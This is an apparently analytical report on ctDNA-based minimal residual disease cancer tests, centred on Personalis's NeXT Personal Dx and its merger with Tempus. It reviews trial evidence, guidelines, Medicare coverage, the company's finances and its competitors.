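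Tempus's tumor-naive test, xM, performed worse than Signatera when both were used on a subset of patients from GALAXY, a large Japanese study of colorectal cancer. Four weeks after surgery, xM had a sensitivity of 61.1% and a specificity of 87.9%, according to *Circulating Tumor DNA-Guided Adjuvant and Post-Adjuvant Therapy in Resected Colorectal Cancer*. *Minimal residual disease testing in gastrointestinal cancers* (Ramaker and Strickler, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which repeated tumor-informed tests detected 88% of colorectal relapses and repeated tumor-naive tests detected 59%. With a single blood sample, the two kinds did about equally well.

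There are other reasons to be cautious about the NeXT Personal studies. Personalis employees co-wrote both TRACERx papers, although public bodies and charities paid for much of the work and neither side could see the other's results during the first study. The plasma in that study had been frozen for two to nine years. Patients in the larger study had surgery before immunotherapy became common around lung operations, so the test may perform differently in patients treated today. Most of the breast, colorectal and immunotherapy figures come from the company's own announcements, which tend to omit confidence intervals.

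Even so, the test probably does predict relapse. Studies have found the link between its results and relapse in several cancers, and other companies' tests show the same link in far larger groups. In GALAXY, which used Signatera on 2,240 patients, those with ctDNA after surgery relapsed or died at about 12 times the rate of those without. It is unclear how much better NeXT Personal is than its rivals, and what doctors should do with the result.

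### Trials that changed treatment

Researchers need a randomized trial to find out whether acting on a result helps. Some trials compare patients whose treatment depends on the test with patients whose doctors decide in the usual way. Others test everyone and randomly assign those who test positive to a drug or to no drug. None of the six trials in this table used NeXT Personal.

| Trial | Patients | Test | Decision the trial examined | Met its main goal? |
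|---|---|---|---|---|
| DYNAMIC | 455, stage II colon cancer | Safe-SeqS, tumor-informed | Whether to give chemotherapy | Yes |
| DYNAMIC-III | 968, stage III colon cancer | Tumor-informed research test | Whether to give lighter or stronger chemotherapy | No |
| COBRA | 635, low-risk stage II colon cancer | Guardant LUNAR, tumor-naive | Whether to give chemotherapy after a positive result | No |
| CIRCULATE | 41 with ctDNA, stage II colon cancer | Tumor-informed research test | Whether to give chemotherapy after a positive result | No |
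| ALTAIR | 243 with ctDNA, colorectal cancer | Signatera, tumor-informed | Whether to give a further drug after standard treatment | No |
| IMvigor011 | 250 with ctDNA, bladder cancer | Signatera, tumor-informed | Whether to give immunotherapy | Yes |

### Giving less treatment

Surgery alone cures most people with stage II colon cancer, which has not reached the lymph nodes. Chemotherapy helps only a few patients, so doctors offer it mainly to those whose tumors have worrying features. In DYNAMIC, a trial in Australia and New Zealand, two thirds of the patients had chemotherapy only if a blood test four or seven weeks after surgery found ctDNA. Doctors treated the other third in the usual way.

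Using the test reduced the share of patients given chemotherapy from 28% to 15%. After five years, 88% of the test group and 87% of the other patients were alive without a relapse. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 5.8 percentage points worse to 8.0 points better with the test, so the trial rules out a large harm but not a small one.

DYNAMIC doesn't show that chemotherapy helped the patients who tested positive, because doctors could offer it to all of them, which left no untreated group with ctDNA for comparison. Fewer patients in the test group had chemotherapy, but Mukherjee, Sarfraz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Circulating tumor DNA in gastrointestinal cancers* that 9.5% of that group received oxaliplatin, a harsher drug that can cause lasting nerve damage, compared with 2.7% of the other group.

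The same investigators then studied a harder case, stage III colon cancer, which has spread to nearby lymph nodes and is nearly always treated with chemotherapy. In DYNAMIC-III, patients without ctDNA received either lighter or standard chemotherapy. In the lighter group, 35% received oxaliplatin, compared with 89% in the standard group, and fewer patients were hospitalized for side effects.

After three years, 85.3% of the lighter group were alive without a relapse, compared with 88.1% of the standard group. The investigators had decided in advance to accept the lighter treatment only if they could rule out a loss of more than 7.5 percentage points. They measured a loss of 2.8 points, but the confidence interval extended to 8.0, so the trial narrowly missed its goal.

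Patients with smaller tumors and few affected lymph nodes did almost equally well on either treatment, 91% against 93%. The lighter treatment may be reasonable for them, because standard chemotherapy adds little benefit and can cause permanent nerve damage. For patients with more advanced tumors, the test missed too much cancer. In all, 95 of the 702 patients without ctDNA relapsed, many of them only in the lungs or the lining of the abdomen, where tumors release little DNA into the blood.

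A more sensitive test could make it safer to withhold treatment, since fewer patients with remaining cancer would test negative. That is a good argument for NeXT Personal, but no randomized trial has yet shown that patients who test negative with it can safely skip chemotherapy.

### Giving more treatment

DYNAMIC-III also included 259 patients with ctDNA. Half received the chemotherapy their doctor had already chosen, usually a two-drug combination. The others were meant to receive stronger treatment, and half of them received three drugs. After two years, 51% of the stronger-treatment group were alive without a relapse, compared with 61% of the standard group. The difference could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign that stronger treatment helped.

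The test identified patients who were more likely to relapse. Three years after surgery, only 49% of the patients with ctDNA were alive without a relapse, compared with 87% of those without it. Among patients with ctDNA, the figure fell from 78% in the quarter with the least ctDNA to 22% in the quarter with the most. The trial failed because the extra treatment didn't work. Ramaker and Strickler note that the three-drug combination had never improved survival over two drugs in patients who had just had surgery.

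COBRA failed for a different reason. It enrolled people with low-risk stage II colon cancer, who don't normally receive chemotherapy. Patients in one group were assigned to chemotherapy if they tested positive for ctDNA. The investigators first checked whether the drugs cleared ctDNA within six months. It disappeared in one of nine patients assigned to chemotherapy and three of seven who weren't, so the investigators stopped the trial.

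Sixteen patients are too few to show that chemotherapy is useless. Surprisingly, ctDNA vanished in nearly half of the untreated patients, compared with only 12% in GALAXY. Some of the COBRA patients probably never had any cancer left.

Suppose 1,000 patients have surgery and 150 will relapse, roughly the rate that Mukherjee and colleagues give for such patients. A test with a specificity of 95% would be positive for about 43 of the 850 who are cured. If it also detected half of the coming relapses, it would be positive for another 75 patients. If everyone who tested positive then had chemotherapy, more than a third of them would be treated for a cancer they no longer have. That share would be higher among patients with a lower risk of relapse.

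CIRCULATE, a German and Austrian trial published in May 2026, came closer to success. The investigators tested patients with stage II colon cancer and randomly assigned those with ctDNA to chemotherapy or to follow-up alone. Three years later, 61% of the group assigned to chemotherapy were alive without a relapse, compared with 38% of the other group. The difference was large but not statistically significant. CIRCULATE closed early, and VJOncology's *Using ctDNA to guide adjuvant chemotherapy for colon cancer* reports that the trial randomized just 41 patients.

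Several patients did not follow their assigned treatment, so the investigators also compared the 21 patients who had chemotherapy as planned with the 15 who went without it as planned, according to CancerNetwork's *Chemo Guided by ctDNA Improves Outcomes in Stage II MSS Colon Cancer* (2026). The figures in that comparison were 77% and 38%, respectively. Leaving people out undoes part of the randomization, though, because patients fit enough to complete chemotherapy may have done better anyway.

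Gunnar Folprecht, the lead investigator, told HMP Global (2026) that the results, together with DYNAMIC and the large observational studies, justify chemotherapy for these patients. Mukherjee and colleagues consider the results promising but not enough to set a rule for treatment. Their reading fits the numbers better. Still, a patient who has just tested positive must decide now whether to have chemotherapy, and CIRCULATE provides a better reason to accept it than patients had before.

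ALTAIR tested a chemotherapy pill, trifluridine/tipiracil, at a later point, in 243 Japanese patients who had ctDNA but clear scans. Most had finished all standard treatment before Signatera found the ctDNA. Half took the pill for six months, and half took a placebo. The median time to relapse or death was 9.3 months with the drug and 5.6 months with the placebo, but the difference was not statistically significant.

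A new analysis, in which specialists re-read the scans without knowing who had taken the drug, did find a significant benefit. Some patients may have had visible tumors at the start that their own doctors had missed. But the investigators did this analysis after they knew the main result, so it carries less weight. Even if the benefit is real, the drug delayed relapse by a few months and doesn't seem to have cured many people.

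### Why the bladder cancer trial succeeded

The IMvigor011 trial is the best evidence that acting on an MRD test can lengthen lives. It followed 761 people after surgeons removed their bladders because cancer had grown into the muscle. Their scans were clear, and they took the Signatera test every six weeks for nine months and once more at a year. The investigators gave 250 patients who tested positive either the immunotherapy drug atezolizumab or a placebo, chosen at random.

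Median survival was 32.8 months with atezolizumab and 21.1 months with the placebo, according to *Immunotherapy in urological cancers*. The drug also doubled the median time to relapse or death, from 4.8 months to 9.9. Severe side effects occurred in 7.3% of patients on the drug and 3.6% of those on the placebo, and fatal side effects occurred in 1.8% of patients on the drug and none on the placebo, according to *European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) congress 2025*.

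The 357 patients who kept testing negative had no further treatment, and 88% were alive without a relapse after two years. That is reassuring, but these patients weren't randomized, so nobody knows whether the drug would have helped the other 12%. The trial also didn't compare waiting for a positive test with giving everyone immunotherapy soon after surgery.

ALTAIR and IMvigor011 used the same test in similar situations, so the drugs, rather than the test, can explain why ALTAIR failed and IMvigor011 succeeded. ALTAIR's drug, trifluridine/tipiracil, shrinks tumors in only about 2% to 4% of patients with advanced colorectal cancer that has resisted other drugs. Researchers had reason to expect more from atezolizumab, the drug in IMvigor011. It hadn't helped bladder cancer patients as a whole in an earlier trial, IMvigor010, but when researchers later tested stored blood, they found that it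 had reduced deaths by about 40% among the patients with ctDNA, according to *Using ctDNA to Inform Adjuvant Therapy for Urologic Malignancies*. IMvigor011 tested that finding and produced almost exactly the same reduction.

Many patients in the earlier trial had already been cured and could gain nothing from the drug, which hid its benefit to those who still had cancer. An MRD test can solve that problem, but only if a drug exists that works on the remaining cancer.

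Colon cancer researchers may have a similar lead. In a US trial of 2,526 patients with stage III disease, the anti-inflammatory drug celecoxib made little difference overall. In a later analysis of 940 of them, described by Ramaker and Strickler, it reduced relapses and deaths by 39% among patients with ctDNA but did not help the rest. Celecoxib is an old drug that is easy to take, so the finding deserves its own trial. Until then, it is as tentative as the atezolizumab result was before IMvigor011, because it comes from an unplanned analysis of a failed trial and nearly two thirds of the patients are missing from it.

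### Do the results carry over to NeXT Personal?

According to *Optimal timing of adjuvant immunotherapy after radical cystectomy in muscle-invasive bladder cancer*, it has not yet been established whether the IMvigor011 result applies to tests other than Signatera or drugs other than atezolizumab. Ramaker and Strickler also consider it difficult to extend results from one test to another. A company that sells an MRD test would still like doctors to read the trial as proof that MRD testing works in general.

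Signatera and NeXT Personal can classify the same patient differently. If a bladder cancer patient has 500 ppm of ctDNA, both tests should detect it, and the result of IMvigor011 very probably applies whichever one the doctor orders. If the patient has 5 ppm, NeXT Personal may be positive and Signatera negative. In IMvigor011, such a patient would not have been treated while Signatera stayed negative, so the trial can't show whether the drug would have helped.

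A smaller amount of cancer might be easier to destroy, in which case earlier treatment would cure more people. But patients with very low ctDNA levels also have a lower risk of relapse, so more of them would endure the drug's side effects without benefit. In ALTAIR, the clearest benefit was among patients whose cancer had spread before surgery, who tended to have more ctDNA. This subgroup of 66 people provides weak evidence that treatment at the lowest levels may help less than hoped.

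Results from trials that reduced treatment are easier to apply to another test. If patients can safely skip chemotherapy after a negative result from a less sensitive test, they should be at least as safe skipping it after a negative result from a more sensitive one. But a more sensitive test gives fewer people a negative result, so fewer avoid chemotherapy.

Black told Busch that the next step is to test whether acting on ctDNA changes outcomes, but that doctors could begin treating patients on the existing evidence. The colon cancer trials are a reason for caution. Stronger chemotherapy for patients with ctDNA also seemed sensible before DYNAMIC-III showed no benefit from it.

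### Learning of a relapse sooner

A long lead time can make a test seem to prolong life when it doesn't. Suppose a woman's lung cancer shows up on a scan 18 months after surgery and she dies at 36 months, 18 months after the relapse was found. If a blood test had found the cancer at 13 months and she had still died at 36, she would have survived 23 months after the relapse was found. The figure is five months longer only because she would have learned of the relapse five months earlier.

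Statisticians call this lead-time bias. Researchers avoid it by randomly assigning patients and counting survival from the same starting point in both groups, as they did in IMvigor011. The TRACERx lead times can't show a survival benefit because that study was not designed to change anyone's treatment.

The test's lead time over scans may also be shorter in practice than the published figures. In INTERCEPT, a study of more than 1,000 US patients with colorectal cancer, most of those with a positive blood test had disease visible on a scan within 90 days. Much of the lead time in other studies may exist only because doctors had no reason to order a scan sooner.

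A prompt scan after a positive test could itself help patients. Surgeons can sometimes cure a relapse by removing one or two small tumors from the liver or lung, and they are more likely to succeed if the tumors are found early. In FIND, a Chinese trial of 584 patients with colorectal cancer, patients in one group who had a positive blood test were scanned immediately and then every two months. Doctors could attempt a cure in 48.1% of relapses in that group, compared with 23.6% in the group with standard follow-up. The investigators don't yet know whether these patients live longer.

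Results at one US hospital were less encouraging. Of 184 patients with colorectal cancer who had repeated blood tests as well as regular scans, 20 had a positive blood test before anything showed on a scan. Surgeons could operate on 11 of them, and only three stayed free of cancer. In 14 other patients, the scan found a relapse while the blood test was negative. The blood tests thus led to a lasting benefit for fewer than 2% of patients, and relying on them alone would have left patients worse off.

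FIND is stronger evidence because it was randomized and its doctors had a plan for what to do after a positive result. But it measured how often doctors attempted a cure, and the US study shows that many such attempts can fail.

Most patients want the information. In BESPOKE, a study of colorectal cancer patients who took the Signatera test in ordinary US practice, 96% valued having the result, and 73% said that a negative result made them less anxious. But these patients had agreed to be tested, and most tested negative. A positive result is much harder for someone with a clear scan and no proven treatment, and Mukherjee and colleagues warn of the psychological burden.

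The case for earlier detection is therefore strongest in cancers where a positive test can lead to a useful next step. A bladder cancer patient can start a drug that lengthens life, and a colorectal cancer patient can have a scan that may find an operable tumor. None of these trials shows a comparable gain for lung or breast cancer, where Personalis has its best evidence of validity.

### What guidelines recommend

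Most guideline committees accept that MRD tests predict relapse but don't recommend using them routinely to choose treatment, according to Ramaker and Strickler's comparison of the positions in force in 2026. For colon cancer, the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of US cancer centers whose guidelines many American doctors follow, describes a positive result as a sign of higher risk. It finds too little evidence to recommend routine use outside a clinical trial.

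The American Society of Clinical Oncology takes a similar view of solid tumors in general. It accepts that the tests may predict relapse, but considers their clinical utility unproven and makes no recommendation for MRD testing or surveillance. In 2022, before the IMvigor011 results were available, the European Society for Medical Oncology found "high evidence of clinical validity" and "no evidence of clinical utility".

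Japan is the exception, as its Society of Medical Oncology strongly recommends MRD testing after colorectal cancer surgery to estimate the risk of relapse and to help choose chemotherapy. The Japanese regulator approved Signatera for colorectal cancer in June 2026. The Japanese recommendation dates from 2024, though, before the results of DYNAMIC-III, ALTAIR and CIRCULATE were published. Both American positions date from 2026, so the two groups of experts were judging different evidence.

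American doctors now routinely use MRD tests in colorectal cancer to decide on chemotherapy and to watch for relapse, according to Ramaker and Strickler, without waiting for their guidelines to change. Two trials could show whether they are right to do so. In CIRCULATE-North America, patients with colon cancer who test negative are randomly assigned to chemotherapy or follow-up alone, and those who test positive are randomly assigned to two drugs or three. In the Japanese trial VEGA, patients who test negative receive either three months of chemotherapy or none.

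## Who pays for MRD tests, and who competes to sell them?

American guideline committees don't yet recommend routine MRD testing, but Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over, pays for it in several cancers. Private insurers pay less reliably. In 2025 and the first half of 2026, Personalis performed thousands of tests and received far less for them than they cost to perform. It covered the difference with money from investors and from its work for drug companies.

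### From the laboratory to the bill

An American laboratory can sell a new test without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if it develops and performs the test in that one laboratory. Inspectors check that the laboratory is competent and that the test measures what it should, but no one has to show that patients do better because of the test.

In 2024, the FDA issued a rule that would have gradually brought laboratory-developed tests under its medical device regulations. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down in March 2025, and the agency withdrew it that September, according to Personalis' 2025 annual report (*Form 10-K*). NeXT Personal Dx is a laboratory-developed test, so Personalis could start selling it in late 2023, two years before Medicare agreed to pay for it.

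When a doctor orders the test, Personalis runs it first and then bills the patient's insurer. Each insurer decides for itself whether to cover the test for that kind of patient and, separately, what rate to pay.

Medicare leaves many coverage decisions to regional contractors. A claim usually goes to the contractor for the laboratory's region, wherever the patient lives, so a laboratory in California can be paid for Medicare patients across the country once California's contractor agrees to cover its test. That contractor and those in many other states rely on the Molecular Diagnostic Services program (MolDX) to review the evidence for genetic tests.

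MolDX reviews each use of an MRD test separately. A company that has won coverage for detecting relapse in breast cancer must submit new evidence to cover the test in lung cancer, and more evidence to cover its use in tracking a drug's effect. This is one reason Personalis spends so much on studies with hospitals, since each successful study can lead to coverage for another group of patients.

Medicare accepts less evidence than the guideline committees want. Personalis attributed its coverage for immunotherapy patients to the Vall d'Hebron study (Personalis, 2026) and a later decision on breast cancer to PREDICT-DNA. Both studies are evidence of clinical validity, so Medicare is paying for the test before anyone has shown its clinical utility.

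### Medicare's four decisions

Personalis' *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report for the second quarter, lists four Medicare decisions on NeXT Personal Dx.

| Use that Medicare covers | Announced | Effective from |
|---|---|---|
| Watching for relapse after treatment, stage II and III breast cancer | November 2025 | October 7, 2025 |
| Watching for relapse, stage I to III non-small cell lung cancer | February 2026 | January 9, 2026 |
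| Monitoring immunotherapy, late-stage solid tumors | May 2026 | March 16, 2026 |
| Monitoring drug treatment before surgery, stage II and III triple-negative or HER2-positive breast cancer | May 2026 | April 6, 2026 |

Each decision took effect some weeks before Personalis announced it, so the company could also be paid for tests it performed between those dates. In their joint merger announcement in July, the companies mentioned only three covered uses, probably because they counted the two for breast cancer as one.

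Personalis applied for coverage of three uses in 2025 and won only the first that year. In late 2025, Personalis (2025) cut its forecast of the year's revenue from reimbursed tests from between $3 million and $6 million to between $1.5 million and $2 million, because coverage was arriving later than planned. The delay also meant that its executives did not receive some stock options that depended on Medicare agreeing to cover certain uses by the end of the year.

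Personalis estimates that about half of new solid tumors occur in people with Medicare. Even for those patients, the four coverage decisions leave gaps, most importantly colorectal cancer, where doctors already use MRD tests routinely. Tempus had been allowed to market NeXT Personal Dx for colorectal cancer since July 2025, but a year later Medicare still did not cover that use. The VICTORI study's high detection rate in colorectal cancer therefore matters to the company's income as well as its reputation.

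### Private insurers

Most younger patients have private insurance, usually through an employer. Some private insurers have paid Personalis, but the others don't have to follow Medicare's decisions. Insurers often wait for a guideline to recommend a test, so they may reject a claim as experimental even when Medicare pays for the same test in an older patient with the same cancer.

State laws have begun to narrow this gap. More than 20 states require insurers to cover tests for biomarkers (measurable signs of disease, such as ctDNA) if the tests have certain kinds of support, which can include a Medicare coverage decision. But these laws don't apply to employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to process the claims, as most large employers do.

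Coverage can look arbitrary to a patient. Two women with the same stage of breast cancer can have the same test in the same week, and Personalis may be paid in full for one and nothing for the other. This may be because only one is old enough for Medicare, or because their employers chose different health plans.

### Selling below cost

Personalis chose to build sales without waiting for insurers. The table shows how many tests it delivered and the revenue they produced.

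| Quarter | Tests delivered | Clinical revenue | Average per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2025 | 2,184 | $0.3 million | $140 |
| Second, 2025 | 3,478 | $0.5 million | $135 |
| Third, 2025 | about 4,400 | – | – |
| Fourth, 2025 | 6,183 | $0.9 million | $145 |
| First, 2026 | 7,815 | $1.4 million | $185 |
| Second, 2026 | 10,384 | $2.5 million | $245 |

The averages are clinical revenue divided by the number of tests. They are approximate because clinical revenue also includes sales of NeXT Dx, an older Personalis test that is used to choose a drug and has been covered by Medicare since 2023.

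The average stayed flat through 2025 and rose by about two thirds in the first half of 2026, as the Medicare decisions took effect. It was still a small fraction of a normal price for such a test; Medicare's fee schedule has listed Signatera, Natera's rival test, at $3,500. If the insurers that paid for NeXT Personal Dx paid a hypothetical average of $1,500, then $245 per test across all tests would mean they paid for about one test in six.

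The cost of a test is harder to work out because Personalis reports a single cost for all its laboratory work, which was $17.6 million in the second quarter of 2026. Dividing that by the number of clinical tests gives about $1,700 per test, which is certainly too high because much of the money was spent on work for drug companies.

The year-over-year change is a better clue to what each test costs Personalis. The company says it delivered 6,906 more diagnostic tests in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and that the cost of those tests rose by $3.2 million, or about $460 for each additional test. The same calculation for the first half of the year gives about $300, so neither figure is precise. Both also leave out the cost of additional laboratory staff.

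Personalis also paid Tempus $3.8 million in fees that quarter for selling the test, or roughly $420 for each of the about 9,000 tests Tempus sold. By these rough numbers, each additional test brought in $245 and cost between $700 and $900, so selling more tests increased losses, at least in the short run.

The first test costs the most because it includes building the patient's panel. A patient who switched to a rival would need a new panel from that company, and the doctor couldn't easily compare the new results with the old ones. So a company that loses money on a patient's first few tests may keep that patient for years, and it will be paid for some of the later tests if coverage improves. Personalis said openly that it was selling ahead of Medicare coverage to gain market share.

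The plan works only if insurers start paying, which Personalis didn't expect to happen quickly. In February 2026, it forecast 43,000 to 45,000 clinical tests for the year and clinical revenue of $10 million to $11 million, or an average of about $240 a test. By August, it said it was on track to increase clinical revenue more than sixfold over 2025, with more than 1,400 doctors ordering the test.

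### Margins, losses and cash

Personalis's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing its services, fell from 32% in 2024 to 13% in the first half of 2026. It was less than 2% in the first quarter, because revenue from other work was low while the number of unpaid tests kept rising. It recovered to 21% in the second quarter, when drug companies sent more samples.

Research, sales and administration cost another $38.3 million in that second quarter, more than the company's revenue of $22.4 million. Personalis' *Form 8-K* (2026) shows a net loss of $31.7 million for the quarter, up from $20.1 million a year earlier. The company had lost $81.3 million in 2025 and expected to lose about $105 million in 2026. It lost $61.7 million in the first six months, which put it on course to lose more than it had expected.

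Revenue rose again in the third quarter, to $25.6 million, above the $21.5 million that analysts had expected (Lincoln, 2026, *Personalis (NASDAQ:PSNL) Announces Quarterly Earnings Results*). The loss was also larger than analysts had expected, at $0.32 a share, or around $34 million based on about 107 million shares outstanding.

Personalis had $212.7 million in cash and short-term investments and almost no debt at the end of June 2026. That was enough for about two years at the $100 million a year it planned to spend, so it was not about to run out of money when it agreed to the merger. But it also relied on selling new shares. It raised $25.5 million that way in the first half of 2026, and without that money its cash would have fallen by about twice as much. It had lost $693 million in total since its founding.

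A company in this position can keep operating as long as investors expect coverage. If Medicare had rejected one of its applications, Personalis might have had to sell shares at a low price when it most needed the money. A larger owner can absorb such a delay more easily.

### Drug companies provide most of the income

Personalis drew a $1.5 billion price because of its MRD test, NeXT Personal Dx, but orders from doctors made up only 11% of the company's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, while drug companies provided 75%.

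| Source of revenue | Second quarter, 2025 | Second quarter, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Drug companies | $11.0 million | $16.8 million |
| Population sequencing | $3.3 million | $3.0 million |
| Clinical tests | $0.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Other diagnostics companies | $2.3 million | none |
| Universities and non-profits | $0.1 million | less than $0.1 million |

Drug companies use NeXT Personal in clinical trials. They can test patients after surgery and enroll only those with ctDNA, as the investigators did with another test in IMvigor011, or measure ctDNA during treatment to get an early sign of whether a drug works. Laboratories like this work because the drug company pays an agreed price for every sample and no insurer has to approve it. If a trial succeeds, the FDA may also approve the test for selecting patients for the new drug, which would give doctors a reason to order that particular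 test.

Personalis also sells other kinds of sequencing to drug companies. One service, ImmunoID NeXT, reads the protein-coding part of a tumor's DNA along with its RNA, the molecules that show which genes are switched on. Researchers use it to study why some tumors respond to immunotherapy and others don't.

This business is vulnerable because it depends on very few customers. Merck provided 37% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, or $8.3 million, up from $1.9 million a year earlier. Excluding Merck, revenue would have fallen by about 8% instead of rising by 30%. Revenue from Moderna fell from about $5 million to less than $3 million. Such swings are normal because customers send many samples while a trial is enrolling patients and few afterward, but they mean that one good quarter doesn't reliably predict the next.

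Merck was also a large shareholder, having bought $50 million of new Personalis shares at $3.56 each in December 2024. Its business accounted for part of Personalis's growth in 2026. There is nothing improper in that, and Merck had been a customer since 2017, but it makes the growth weaker evidence of demand among drug companies in general. Revenue from drug companies other than Merck fell slightly over the year.

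Natera, Personalis's main rival, used to be another of its large customers. In 2021, Natera began paying Personalis to sequence patients' tumors, the first step in designing a Signatera test. This work produced 30% of Personalis's revenue in 2024. Natera then moved the work to its own laboratory, and its commitment to send a minimum number of samples ended in mid-2025. By the second quarter of 2026, it was sending none. Personalis therefore lost a dependable source of income while it was paying for thousands of tests that competed with Signatera.

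Population sequencing means reading the genomes of large numbers of people for research. All of Personalis's revenue from it comes from the Million Veteran Program, a study run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs to find links between genes and disease. The program's orders have varied with government budgets, from $30.9 million in 2020 to $7.5 million in 2024 and $13.5 million in 2025. The contract sets no deadlines for individual samples, so Personalis can run them when its machines would otherwise be idle.

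### A therapy made from a patient's mutations

Moderna's payments relate to intismeran autogene, a cancer therapy that Moderna and Merck are developing and make separately for each patient. Like NeXT Personal, it starts from a list of the tumor's mutations.

The blood test can use nearly any mutation, but the therapy needs ones that change a protein in a way the immune system might recognize. Software predicts which altered protein fragments, called neoantigens, are likely to appear on the surface of tumor cells and provoke an immune attack. Moderna then makes a strand of messenger RNA with instructions for up to 34 of them. The patient receives it by injection, along with Merck's immunotherapy drug Keytruda, and the immune system learns to identify cells that carry those fragments.

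Moderna and Merck first tested the combination at scale in KEYNOTE-942, a trial of 157 people whose melanoma (a skin cancer) had been completely removed by surgery but was likely to return. In the main results, published in 2024, 79% of patients who received the therapy and Keytruda were alive without a relapse after 18 months, compared with 62% of those who received Keytruda alone. Relapses and deaths were 44% less frequent with the combination, although the confidence interval just included no benefit.

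Such therapies appeal to Personalis because every patient who receives one needs a tumor sequenced first. An approved product could turn an irregular flow of trial samples into steady work, and patients whose tumors had already been sequenced would be natural candidates for an MRD test. But Personalis warns investors that a customer with an approved drug may still choose another laboratory or do the sequencing itself, as Natera did.

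### The $20 billion market

In their merger announcement, Tempus and Personalis called MRD testing "a $20 billion opportunity". The figure appears in Personalis' *Form 8-K* (2026) of July 20 as a statement by both companies, with no source or calculation. They did cite the American Cancer Society for the 2.1 million new cancer diagnoses they expected in the United States in 2026.

An estimate of this kind normally multiplies the number of patients who could have the test by the number of tests each would have in a year and the price per test. For example, two million patients having four tests a year at $2,500 each would make a $20 billion market, though many other combinations would give the same total. The result is very sensitive to each assumption. Halving both the number of patients and the number of tests per patient would reduce it to $5 billion.

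Dividing $20 billion by 2.1 million new patients gives about $9,500 each. That would buy nearly three tests per patient at $3,500 a test, or more than six at $1,500. Some of these patients would never have the test, because people with leukemia have no solid tumor to sequence and some people with very early cancers have too low a risk of relapse for monitoring to make much sense.

On the other hand, patients can be monitored for years, so those who might be tested in any one year include people diagnosed earlier. More than 18 million Americans are living after a cancer diagnosis. A mature market of $20 billion is therefore conceivable if insurers pay for repeated testing in most cancers, though that is far above any company's current sales.

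Personalis expected clinical revenue of at most $11 million in 2026, about 0.05% of the claimed $20 billion market. Natera reported about 211,000 cancer tests in the third quarter of 2025, nearly all of them Signatera, and received roughly $1,200 a test on average. At that rate, its cancer test sales would be about $1 billion a year, or 5% of the claimed market. The rest of the estimate depends on doctors ordering more tests and, above all, on insurers paying for them.

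### The rivals

Natera leads the market by a wide margin. In the third quarter of 2025, it performed nearly 50 times as many cancer tests as Personalis. It also had a long head start on payment. Medicare covered its Signatera test for colorectal, bladder and breast cancer, among other uses, before it covered NeXT Personal Dx at all. Researchers have used Signatera in most of the large studies, including a bladder cancer trial in which treatment guided by the test lengthened patients' lives, so doctors who want proof of benefit have the most reason to choose it.

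The companies differ mainly in whether they need a piece of the tumor and in how many mutations they follow.

| Company | MRD test | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Natera | Signatera | Tumor-informed; 16 mutations in the original version, with a newer version based on the whole genome |
| Personalis (Tempus) | NeXT Personal Dx | Tumor-informed; up to about 1,800 mutations from the whole genome |
| Exact Sciences (Abbott) | Oncodetect | Tumor-informed; up to 5,000 mutations in the newest version |
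| Haystack Oncology (Quest) | Haystack MRD | Tumor-informed; up to 50 mutations |
| NeoGenomics | RaDaR | Tumor-informed; up to 48 mutations in the original version |
| Guardant Health | Reveal | Tumor-naive; methylation patterns |

Guardant's Reveal, like Tempus's xM, is quicker and more convenient than a tumor-informed test such as Personalis's, but it probably misses more relapses. Medicare began covering Reveal for colorectal cancer in early 2025. Guardant also already sells many doctors a blood test for choosing a drug.

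Abbott and Quest are dangerous competitors because of their reach. Quest runs one of the country's largest networks for drawing and testing blood. Abbott sells medical products around the world, and in March 2026 it bought Exact Sciences, which had already built a large sales force for Cologuard, its screening test for colon cancer. Medicare has covered Exact's MRD test, Oncodetect, for colorectal cancer since 2025. That gives Abbott a way into the largest established use of MRD tests, where Personalis had no Medicare coverage.

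The newest version of Oncodetect also threatens the main selling point of NeXT Personal. In 2023, Personalis could advertise that its test used the whole genome and well over a thousand mutations, while its larger rivals' tests didn't. By 2026, both Natera and Exact Sciences offered whole-genome versions of their tests. The number of mutations alone isn't a reliable way to rank tests, since one with 5,000 poorly chosen mutations could perform worse than one with 1,800 good ones. Still, Personalis can no longer assume that doctors who want a highly sensitive test will choose NeXT Personal.

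Most independent makers of these tests have found it hard to stay independent. Quest bought Haystack in 2023. Natera bought Foresight Diagnostics, which had developed its own very sensitive method, in December 2025. In August 2026, Personalis expected Foundation Medicine, a cancer testing company owned by the drug maker Roche, to complete its purchase of SAGA Diagnostics within weeks. These acquisitions make sense because a small company that invents a good test then has to pay for years of studies, a national sales force and thousands of tests that no insurer covers.

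Other competitors include Myriad Genetics, Labcorp, Caris Life Sciences and Veracyte. Several already sell other tests to cancer doctors, so they can add an MRD test to an existing visit or order form. With so many sellers, prices could fall as coverage spreads, which would make market estimates based on today's prices too high.

### Who is allowed to sell a tumor-informed test?

Patents can limit which companies sell MRD tests. In 2023, Natera sued NeoGenomics, claiming that its RaDaR test infringed Natera's patents. That December, a federal judge in North Carolina barred most new sales of RaDaR but let patients already using it continue. An appeals court upheld the order in July 2024, and NeoGenomics had to develop a different version of the test.

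The order against RaDaR rested on a Natera patent that covered a particular way of copying selected fragments of cell-free DNA. Other companies can offer tumor-informed tests without infringing that patent if they prepare their samples differently. NeXT Personal uses probes to capture the fragments, so the ruling doesn't automatically apply to it. But Natera holds many other patents, and it gained more when it bought Foresight.

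Personalis reported owning 36 patents in the United States and 26 abroad at the end of 2025. Some cover the use of a patient's sequencing data to build a personal test for relapse, and others cover ways of combining data from the whole genome with data from its protein-coding part. The U.S. patents expire between 2033 and 2042. In 2024, Personalis and Myriad agreed to let each other use their patents on MRD testing, which removed the risk of a costly patent dispute between them.

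Patents like these are useful partly because they deter lawsuits. A rival that sues Personalis has to consider whether its own test infringes one of the 36, and both sides may decide that a license is cheaper than a trial. The patents can also discourage newcomers, who have no patents to offer in exchange.

Companies also sue each other over advertising. In November 2024, a California jury ordered Natera to pay Guardant $292.5 million for misleading doctors about how well Reveal performed compared with Signatera. A company that advertises its test as the most sensitive could face a similarly large award if the claim is misleading.

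Personalis acknowledges that it has received letters accusing it of false advertising and patent infringement, but it wasn't involved in any significant lawsuit at the end of June 2026. Any future claim by a rival over NeXT Personal will be a problem for Tempus, which can spend much more on a defense than Personalis could but also has much more to lose.

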